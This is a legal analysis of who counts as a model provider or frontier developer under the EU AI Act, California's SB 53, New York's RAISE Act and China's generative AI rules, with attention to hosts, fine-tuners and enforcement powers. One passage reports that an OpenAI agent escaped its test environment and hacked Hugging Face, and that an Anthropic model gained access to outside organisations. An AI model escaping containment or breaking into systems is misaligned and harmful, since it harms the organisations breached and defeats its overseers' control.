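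But an integrator doesn't fit the statutory definition either. Article 3 requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a company that builds Tencent's model into a product has done neither. Paragraph 59 of the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, already stretches the Act. Extending that paragraph to hosts would stretch the Act further, and courts are usually reluctant to uphold a fine for breaching a duty that the law did not clearly state. The host therefore has the better argument under the present text. An integrator challenging its own status could make much the same argument, and if it won, an excluded model could be on sale in the EU with no provider.

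### Meeting the duties without the training data

An integrator that becomes the provider under paragraph 59 is in a worse position than a company that modifies an ordinary model. The modifying company's duties cover only its own changes, but the guidelines set no such limit for the integrator, which has made no changes to which its duties could be limited.

Suppose a software company in Vienna becomes the provider of an ordinary model in this way. It can test the model and tell its customers what the model can and can't do. But it can't reconstruct how the developer chose and cleaned the data, and it can only guess at the energy consumption.

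The company could write a copyright policy for data it might collect in future, but it cannot make the developer's past data collection comply with the notices of European rights holders. It also could not honestly write the public summary unless the developer had already disclosed what was in the training data. The Commission makes some allowance for missing information about training data for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, but it gives no similar relief to integrators.

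If the model had systemic risk, some of the safety duties would be easier for the company to meet, because anyone who holds the weights can run evaluations and adversarial tests. The company could also monitor its own product and report incidents. But it could correct a fault in the original training only by retraining the model, and it would have no control over copies elsewhere.

The company could ask the developer for the missing information, but a developer that has excluded the EU to avoid its rules has little reason to help anyone comply with them. If the developer agreed to supply documents and license the model for use in the EU, it would probably undo the exclusion and become the provider itself.

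So the exception effectively bans most integrators from using excluded models. The Vienna company cannot fully comply, and as a provider it risks a fine of up to €15 million even if its turnover is €40 million. Its safest course is to choose another model. Regulators may be content with that, since it keeps undocumented models out of European products. If so, an explicit ban on integrating excluded models would be clearer than duties the integrator cannot meet.

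### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use four main powers against providers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three that escalate, with fines behind them:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand the access it needs.
3. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
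4. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules or for failing to cooperate with any of these measures.

The 3% limit on fines is higher than the €15 million alternative for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, but the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official online text, sets the same 3% limit for every kind of breach. A fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, the provider has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

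The AI Office still treats technical talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In a later stage called a structured dialogue, a provider can promise to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

A separate regulation sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The March 2026 draft would have let the Commission demand access to weights, source code and the machines running a model, and make the provider turn off any logging of the inspectors' activity. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) also describes a power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before formal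 proceedings begin. The draft gave the Commission five years from a breach to impose a fine, extendable to ten if it took certain steps in the meantime.

When a foreign developer releases its model's weights, the AI Office needs the developer's cooperation to use some of these powers but not others. It can test K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission because anyone can download the weights. But it needs Moonshot, or a representative with the right files, to find out what was in the training data and what the company's own safety tests showed. Moonshot could therefore hinder an investigation far more by withholding documents than by refusing access to the model.

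Collecting a fine could also be difficult. Courts in EU countries enforce the Commission's fines, but Chinese courts are not obliged to. A developer with European subsidiaries, bank accounts or large contracts would risk losing assets or business if it didn't pay. A lab with no revenue or assets in Europe could ignore a €15 million fine, though it would find it hard to do business in the EU later.

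Staffing is another limit. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit has reason to concentrate on developers that respond to it, even though unresponsive ones may need more attention.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, including how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release.

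Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model providers in the EU, confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. In his view, the letters showed that the AI Office expected providers to have already classified their models, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The security questions did not go to every developer of an advanced model, because the AI Office was already in close contact with some. A company could therefore receive a letter without being accused of anything, or receive none without having satisfied the AI Office. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second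 one, and the company then risks a fine.

*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission did not identify the recipients. A spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Asian companies could include Chinese developers, but they could also be Japanese or South Korean. The AI Office's criteria for choosing who received the copyright questions would cover any Chinese lab that had not published a summary.

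Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that both companies received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. OpenAI's agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

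OpenAI and Anthropic both train their own models, so neither case shows how the AI Office treats a host or a modifier. Even a letter to Amazon would not settle that, because Amazon also makes models and has signed the EU's code of practice for model providers. The questions suit original developers best, since a host could explain how it monitors its customers but not which copyrighted works another company used in training.

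### Recalling a model whose weights are public

The AI Office's most drastic power is to have a model withdrawn or recalled, and open weights weaken this power more than any other. In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the product back from customers or disables it. The developer of a closed model can do both, but the developer of an open-weight model can switch off only its own service.

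If the Commission asked Moonshot to recall K3, the company could close its API and chatbot to EU customers, delete the weights from its Hugging Face page and stop issuing updates. It could also ask hosts to stop offering the model in the EU. But copies people had already downloaded would remain, and anyone who had one could upload it to another site.

Moonshot's contracts might make a recall more effective than this suggests. Its K3 licence requires large hosts to sign separate agreements. If those agreements let Moonshot end sales in the EU, it could use them to stop most of the large cloud companies from selling K3 there. A host with $5 million in revenue falls below the licence's threshold and needs no such agreement, and a company running K3 on its own machines may have no relationship with Moonshot at all. The developer of a model under a plain MIT licence would have no comparable way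 to pressure even large hosts.

A recall would therefore mainly affect customers who rent access from large hosts. For K3, that could mean most European customers, because few companies can run so large a model themselves. If the Commission was concerned that K3 made hacking easier, a recall would slow down new users but would not stop criminal groups that already had the weights and the machines to run them.

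A host would not have to obey a recall addressed to Moonshot. Article 93 lets the European Commission make such requests only to providers, and under the EU's founding treaties, a decision addressed to particular companies binds only them. If the Commission asks Moonshot to withdraw K3, a US host that is not a provider and has no contract with Moonshot can keep selling API access to it in France, and the Commission cannot fine the host under Article 101 for doing so.

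If the host also ran a public chat page, the authorities could act against the page under their separate powers over AI systems that present a risk. They would have no similar power over the API behind it. The urgent measures in the March draft would not change this, because a regulation on procedure cannot give hosts duties that the Act does not contain.

Many large hosts would probably stop selling a recalled model anyway. Their business customers would not want to build products on it, and a host that kept selling it would struggle to deny knowing of the danger if someone later sued. But the Commission would be relying on the hosts' caution, and those most willing to keep selling are likely to be small companies outside the EU with little to lose there.

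## Who counts as a frontier developer in California

A company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer under California's SB 53. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model probably isn't one either, unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. But the conclusion about fine-tuning depends on a disputed reading of the Act, which is unclear about whether a company that modifies a model must also count the compute used to train the original.

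The dispute matters most to large companies outside the AI industry. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. If the original model's compute counts, any of them could become subject to SB 53's heaviest duties by lightly fine-tuning a large enough open-weight model to answer customers' questions.

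### The two definitions

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines both "frontier developer" and "frontier model". Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

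Subdivision (h) of the Act, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the 10^26 threshold.

The definitions work well together when one company does all the training. If a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier developer. It can't avoid that status by treating the reinforcement learning as a separate project.

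These definitions are harder to apply when one company trains a model and another modifies it. Under one reading, which can be called the own-compute reading, the modifier has "used" only the compute for its own training. Under the inherited-compute reading, it must also count the compute used to train the model it started from, because subdivision (h) refers to subdivision (i), which counts the original training run.

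### Three modifications

The table applies both readings to three companies, each modifying a base model that an unrelated company trained.

| Compute the modifier adds | Compute behind the base | Is the result a frontier model? | Frontier developer, counting only its own compute? | Frontier developer, counting inherited compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
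| 1.2 × 10^26 | Any amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding 10^24 operations of training to a model takes about 700,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.4 million, which a small firm could afford. This is only 1/300 of the compute used to train the base model, but the inherited-compute reading gives the firm the same legal status as the lab that trained the base. If the firm's revenue is below $500 million, it owes only the basic duties, while a bank or retailer above that threshold would need a full safety framework.

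The own-compute reading spares both companies, but it fails when a modifier adds 6 × 10^25 operations to a base of 5 × 10^25. The modifier has spent roughly $84 million at the same prices, and the finished model has passed 10^26 operations. Neither company used that much compute itself, so under this reading the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it or tell the state if it causes a disaster.

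One could avoid this odd result by reading subdivision (i) to count only one company's training, so that the finished model is not a frontier model. The definitions would then be consistent, but no one would have duties under this reading either.

A company that adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $170 million, is a frontier developer on either reading. It can determine this without knowing how much compute was used to train the base model.

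### Which reading is stronger

The wording of subdivision (h) favours counting only the modifier's own compute, because it refers to the compute "the person" has used. A company that downloads a model's weights benefits from the compute used to train them, but in ordinary English the company has not used that compute itself.

The inherited-compute reading also makes the words "has used" redundant. Every frontier model takes more than 10^26 operations by definition, so anyone who had trained one would automatically meet the condition. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. A supporter could reply that the condition is there for companies that have only begun training and have no finished model to measure, but that would explain only the words "intends to use".

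*More on SB 53* relies on the same words to conclude that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no obligations. A commenter on the post disputed this, asking why the original training run would not count when subdivision (i) expressly includes it. The best answer is that subdivision (i) counts the original run toward the model's total computing power, which decides whether the model is a frontier model, but not toward the computing power the modifier has used.

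#### How the wording changed

The drafting history supports the same reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, contains an earlier version of the definition. It covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and the count included modifications to a preceding model but did not specify who made them. The final Act counts only modifications "the developer applies" and adds the condition about the compute the person has used. Both changes tie the compute to a particular company. The committee's later analysis does not explain them, but it is hard to see why lawmakers would have added the words if they wanted inherited compute to count.

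That later analysis, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute. A firm spending $1.4 million on fine-tuning needs far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the description is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee had used almost the same phrase in July for a draft that lacked the condition on the person's own compute, and may have just kept the old wording.

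Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a statement in the July analysis that the bill applied only to AI companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. That description doesn't fit a company that only lightly fine-tunes a model.

The legislature's findings at the start of the Act also give some support to the own-compute reading. In them, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and accepts that further legislation may be needed if those companies' models become dangerous. But it also says that the public should learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems. A modified frontier model can be one of those systems, no matter who modified it.

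#### The case for counting inherited compute

The main argument for the inherited-compute reading is that the alternative leaves powerful models unsupervised. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) warns that companies such as Cursor, the legal AI firm Harvey and Character.AI could avoid SB 53 by fine-tuning open-weight models, even if their products were at or near the frontier. He says the statute seems to require counting compute cumulatively, but he bases this on the definition of a frontier model and does not discuss the condition about the compute a developer has used.

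Curl acknowledges that his reading might technically make Airbnb a frontier developer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and could fine-tune a large enough one for customer service. To avoid this result, he would count cumulative compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft.

This would spare Airbnb, but it would be a new rule, because the present definitions don't depend on a company's business. It would also be hard to apply. A bank with 300 machine-learning engineers has a large AI operation without selling any AI, and a start-up with ten employees may do nothing except fine-tune models.

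Counting inherited compute also requires modifiers to know a figure that developers often keep secret, whereas a company can work out how much compute it is about to use itself. As Curl notes, Alibaba did not disclose the compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a modifier nor a regulator could be sure whether a modified version had crossed the threshold. The EU gives modifiers a substitute figure when they don't know the original compute, but SB 53 does not.

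Counting compute is harder when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, another adds 2 × 10^25, and a third adds 10^24. The finished model has taken 1.11 × 10^26 operations. But subdivision (i) lists only the original run and what "the developer" adds, which for the third company comes to 9.1 × 10^25. Its model could therefore fall below the threshold even though the version it started from, which had less training, was above it. A court could avoid this result by treating the list as incomplete, since the general definition covers all the compute used to train the model.

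The own-compute reading is stronger, but a court might still hesitate to apply it to a company that had spent $84 million taking a model past the threshold. Such a company would be wise to publish the short transparency report anyway, since the report costs almost nothing compared with the training.

### Hosts and the word "deploy"

SB 53 defines "deploy" broadly enough to cover hosting. A company deploys a frontier model when it makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A cloud company that sells API access to someone else's frontier model therefore deploys it.

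A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training a frontier model, or starting to train one, not by deploying one. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. A host that has never trained or begun to train a frontier model has no obligations under SB 53, however powerful the model it hosts and however many customers it serves.

Summaries written for businesses can obscure this. One in the National Law Review says that New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, creates obligations for organisations "developing or deploying" frontier models, so a cloud provider could easily conclude that hosting a model is enough to be covered. Another National Law Review summary, of SB 53, correctly ties coverage to training. But it omits the condition about the compute a person has used, so a company that fine-tunes models would not learn from it that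 its own coverage is open to dispute.

A company that only hosts a model may still report a critical safety incident voluntarily, because the state must provide a reporting channel for the public as well as for frontier developers. Officials must review frontier developers' reports but don't have to review anyone else's.

#### Hosts that also train frontier models

The law is less clear about a host that is already a frontier developer because it trains its own models. Suppose Google, which trains Gemini, also sells access to another company's new frontier model through its cloud. Google is then a frontier developer deploying a new frontier model, so on a literal reading it would have to publish a transparency report for a model it didn't make.

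Other parts of the Act suggest that lawmakers did not intend this. A large frontier developer's safety framework covers its own frontier models, and a frontier developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models. A large developer's transparency report must also summarise risk assessments done under that framework. Google would have no such assessments for a model outside its framework, so the better reading is that it reports only on its own models. But the transparency report rule refers to "a new frontier model", not to one of the developer's own, and someone who wanted large cloud companies to do more could argue that lawmakers chose the broader wording on purpose.

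Under the literal reading, two hosts selling the same model would have different duties. Google would need to publish a report, while a cloud company that had trained no models would not.

### "Substantially modified", but by whom?

A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. *More on SB 53* objects that the bill doesn't say whose modifications count. If a stranger, possibly anonymous, substantially modifies an open-weight model, the original developer may not know about it. The post warns that the developer could then be fined for something it cannot control.

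Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a similar complaint. According to the committee's September analysis, they wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations do not cover models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted law does not include that statement.

A frontier developer generally does not owe a new transparency report when another company modifies its model, because the duty arises when the developer itself deploys the modified version. Suppose a lab publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it and puts the new weights on Hugging Face. The lab owes no new report because the start-up deployed the modified version.

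If the lab then offered the start-up's version through its own cloud service, it would be a frontier developer deploying a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The Act makes no exception for changes made by others, so the lab should publish a report before it begins selling access.

The criticism has more force for incident reports. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Suppose criminals removed the refusals from a lab's model and used it in a cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage. The attack would certainly have something to do with the model the lab released, which may be enough for a phrase as loose as "pertaining to", although the lab could argue that the criminals' version was no longer its model. The deadline runs from the day the lab discovers the incident, so it would not break the rule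 by failing to report an attack it didn't know about. Once it read about the attack in the news, it would be safer to report.

The Act also doesn't define "substantially". Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report, so each can set its own standard. Frontier developers with less revenue don't need a framework, so they have no such standard to follow.

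### When a large company buys a modifier

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner, so a small investor without control is not one.

Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train an open-weight model further. It is a frontier developer but not a "large frontier developer." If a retailer with $20 billion in revenue buys the start-up, it takes on the heavier duties of a large frontier developer and becomes liable to civil penalties, even though its staff and model are the same.

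If the start-up added only 10^24 operations, the same purchase would make it a large frontier developer only if inherited compute counts. Otherwise the start-up would not be a frontier developer at all, and the retailer's billions would be irrelevant because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers. Whether inherited compute counts could therefore affect what a buyer is willing to pay.

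It is unclear when the start-up's status changes. If the retailer completes the purchase in June 2027, the natural reading is that the two become affiliates that day and the retailer's 2026 revenue counts immediately. The start-up could argue that revenue counts only if the companies were affiliates when they earned it, in which case the heavier duties would begin in January 2028.

The Act expressly counts affiliates' revenue, but not their compute. One subsidiary could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another could add the same amount. If only a company's own compute counts, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, although the group has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the parent company planned and paid for both runs, the state would have a good argument that the parent itself "initiated the training" and used all the compute. Adding affiliates to the compute test would remove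 the doubt.

### SB 1047's rule for fine-tuning

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have set a clear rule for companies that modify models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A covered model was, broadly, one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

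The bill called unmodified copies and copies with less fine-tuning "derivatives". The original developer kept some responsibility for them. For example, before releasing its model, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop derivatives from causing critical harm.

By September 2024, SB 1047 also had a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener argued that this reflected concerns from the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A company that modified a model counted only its "own additional compute" toward that sum, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

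SB 1047 would have settled two of the three cases. A company that added 10^24 operations to a base of 3 × 10^26 would have made a derivative and would not have been a developer. One that added 1.2 × 10^26 would have been a developer if it met the cost threshold. In the third case, a company added 6 × 10^25 operations to a base of 5 × 10^25. That was twice the fine-tuning threshold, but the fine-tuning rule applied only when the base was itself a covered model, and this base was too small. The company would have been a developer only if the general 10^26 threshold included the base's compute, a question SB 53 also leaves open.

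Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, helps with interpreting SB 53, which he also wrote. SB 1047 made companies responsible for models they fine-tuned above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, which suggests that Wiener dropped the idea of regulating modifiers as such. It would be surprising if he had instead replaced the threshold with a rule that covered companies adding almost no compute.

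SB 1047's approach was a reasonable compromise. Light fine-tuning fell below its compute threshold, and a company modifying a model could compare its own compute with that threshold without knowing the exact amount used to train the base model. The company still had to know whether the base model was a covered model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law now resembles California's so closely that those who modify models face much the same uncertainty there. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm summary, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, but deploying one does not by itself make someone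 a frontier developer.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original Act covered any model made through knowledge distillation from a frontier model, as well as models that exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The amendment removed the distillation rule and the cost threshold, and adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, which counts affiliates' revenue.

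The change to New York's definition matters for small models that imitate large ones. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a new model on the answers of a frontier model that took 5 × 10^26. New York's original definition covered the new model, but under the amended one its training compute is only a hundredth of the threshold. It also falls short in California, where the frontier model's operations don't count toward its total because it is not a modified version of that model.

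Curl suggests that when a developer distils a large model, by training a small one to imitate it, California may need to count the large model's compute towards the small model's total. Otherwise, he argues, a developer could train a large model and release only a small one with similar abilities. The small model would indeed need no transparency report. But a company that trained the large model itself would still be a frontier developer, and if its revenue was high enough, its safety framework would have to cover internal use of that model. The gap is larger for a company that distils somebody else's model, because it has trained no frontier model and so is not a frontier developer.

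New York has at least addressed incidents involving modified models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's signing statement, which describes her agreement with lawmakers. Under that agreement, when an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the original developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This implies that the developer might report such incidents, but it does not require the developer to investigate the third party's changes. California could adopt the same rule without losing anything.

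Neither Cooley nor the other law-firm summary mentions a rule for a company that buys a finished model. If training alone decides who the developer is, a company that buys the weights and all rights to a frontier model does not become its frontier developer in either state, and the seller keeps that status even if it no longer has a copy. Buying the whole company avoids this problem because the company that trained the model still exists and keeps its duties.

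### The review of California's definitions

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has not publicly taken a position on inherited compute. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* review page, the department repeated the three statutory definitions and invited comments on each until the end of May 2026.

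The department cannot settle the question by itself, because the Act only lets it send recommendations to the legislature. Curl writes, however, that the department can update the definition. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power before passing the bill. Unless they amend the Act, a court will probably have to choose between the readings when the Attorney General sues a modifier.

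Under the Act, the department should look for a definition that lets companies tell before training whether it covers them, is simple to apply, and lets outsiders verify the result. The department must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow any federal definition that suits the Act's purposes. A test that counts only a modifier's own compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders can't easily verify any compute test because companies rarely publish their compute figures.

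A fixed threshold for a modifier's own compute, such as SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 operations, would meet these criteria better than Curl's proposal. If it applied whenever the finished model exceeded 10^26 operations, it would also cover the company that added 6 × 10^25 operations to a base model of 5 × 10^25. Modifiers would sometimes have to estimate the base model's compute, but only if they planned to spend tens of millions of dollars.

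*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. According to the report, the Act has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a change in California could spread.

California may also be moving toward regulating many more companies. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. They include mandatory safety standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and the power to order emergency shutdowns. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to standards for "all AI developers" in one place and "all AI companies" in another. Only a law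 written for AI companies could cover a cloud company that hosts models but doesn't develop them.

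## How China assigns responsibility for a hosted or fine-tuned model

A company that hosts or fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a regulated provider under Chinese law when it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute it has used. Its duties mainly concern the content the service produces and the data behind it.

A company that fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens of travel advice uses about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 20 minutes on a single Nvidia H100. The lowest compute threshold at which the EU would normally treat the company as a provider is almost 70,000 times higher. In China, the company becomes a provider as soon as it opens a travel chatbot to the public. A Chinese lab that used 10^27 FLOP on a model but kept it for its own researchers would not be a provider.

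### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 22, as translated in China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*, defines a provider as an "entity or individual that utilizes generative AI technologies to provide Generative AI Services", including through an API. This definition does not depend on who trained the model. A generative AI service is one that produces text, images, audio or video for the public.

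Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that fine-tunes a model to help its own staff write reports therefore has no duties under the Measures.

The Measures don't define "the public". The Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) thinks selling only to businesses does not automatically put a service outside the rules. If a company sells a customer-service bot to a shop and the shop's customers use it, the company may well be offering a service to the public. A trial version can also count once enough people are testing it.

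Several companies can be providers for the same product. Suppose a Beijing lab sells API access to a travel company, whose app uses the lab's model to answer travellers' questions. The travel company is clearly a provider. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* says the lab may be one too, because the Measures could cover both the developer and the company that deals with consumers. The EU, by contrast, focuses on the company that developed the model.

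The Measures also cover foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, but regulators can act more easily against a local reseller. In the first half of 2024, Chongqing's internet regulator found a small studio offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment and ordered it to shut the service down, even though the studio had no part in making ChatGPT. The case appears in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, the law firm 观韬's guide to using models such as DeepSeek.

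### Filing and registration

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and file with the CAC if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot plainly could, while a tool that only removes noise from recordings probably couldn't.

The Guangzhou city government's guide to filing and registration sets out the steps. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own service and submits a safety assessment report, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content filters and one without, to see what the model produces by itself. The provincial office tests the service and sends it to the national CAC for a second review. If the CAC approves, it issues a filing number.

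Registration is a lighter procedure for services that directly call a model already on file, through an API or by other means. The company doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, and the local CAC office handles the registration.

Registration is now the more common route for new services. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing and 224 completed registration, bringing the totals to 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, prominently in the app or on its details page. Users in China can therefore find out whose model a product uses, which users elsewhere often can't.

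The CAC's description of registration does not mention fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model probably needs a full filing. Registration covers only services that directly call a filed model, and a model with new weights is not the one officials tested. Even light fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the original's test results may be a poor guide to the new version. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, by AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures, also recommends registration for products that use a filed model directly.

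| What the company does | Is it a provider? | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Offers its own model to the public | Yes | Filing |
| Calls another company's filed model through an API in a public app | Yes | Registration |
| Does the same but adds its own instructions and a search tool | Yes | Registration |
| Fine-tunes a filed open-weight model and offers the result to the public | Yes | Probably filing |
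| Fine-tunes an unfiled open-weight model and offers the result to the public | Yes | Filing |
| Fine-tunes any model for its own staff | No | None |

The table assumes that each public service could shape public opinion, and it leaves out two harder cases. In the first, a company downloads a filed open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own servers. This could count as calling a model "in some other way", but the company gets only the weights, not the filters that officials tested with the original service. In the second, a customer fine-tunes a filed model through its developer's API. The developer still runs the model, but the customer is calling a version that officials have never seen. In either case, a careful company would ask its provincial office before launching.

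#### Apple's filing

Apple's recent filing shows how the CAC treats a product that combines several companies' technology. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for AI services that run on phones, one for each of seven brands, including Huawei and Samsung. These were the first filings for models on phones that the CAC had made public, according to 财新网's *Apple智能等7款手机端侧模型完成备案 阿里千问将集成至国行苹果终端* (2026). 李 (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, reports that Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) made the "Apple Intelligence" filing. Alibaba was to supply its Qwen model for the service.

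Registration might have been enough if Apple's product had only called Qwen over the internet. The full filing suggests that the CAC regards what runs on the phone as Apple's own service, regardless of what Alibaba contributes. In November Apple added tablets and laptops to the filing, according to a headline on 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Building on a US open-weight model

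For a time, China's technical rules effectively barred companies from building public services on US open-weight models. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, required anyone using a third party's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. A start-up could therefore fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 for a Chinese chatbot only if someone had filed Llama 2 itself. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, read the rule the same way in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

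The rule applied to trained models, not to their designs. A start-up could still copy Llama's published architecture and train its own model from random weights, but it would have to pay for the whole training run.

The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its requirements for models do not include the earlier rule that the base model be on file.

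A Chinese company can therefore probably build a public service on a US open-weight model now, but the company must file that service itself. Article 7 of the Measures also requires the company to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, so it must comply with the model's licence.

The hardest part may be accounting for the training data. The standard covers both pre-training data and later training data. In the assessment, reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. A start-up that fine-tunes a Meta model on 50,000 Chinese conversations can pass such a check for its own data, but it has no way to sample the text Meta used for training. The standard does not specify how to treat data used to train another developer's model. If the base is a filed Chinese model, officials have at least reviewed its developer's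 account of the data.

Institutions also record where a base model comes from. Peking University's registration form for campus AI projects, for example, asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model whether the base model is Chinese or foreign and whether it is on file.

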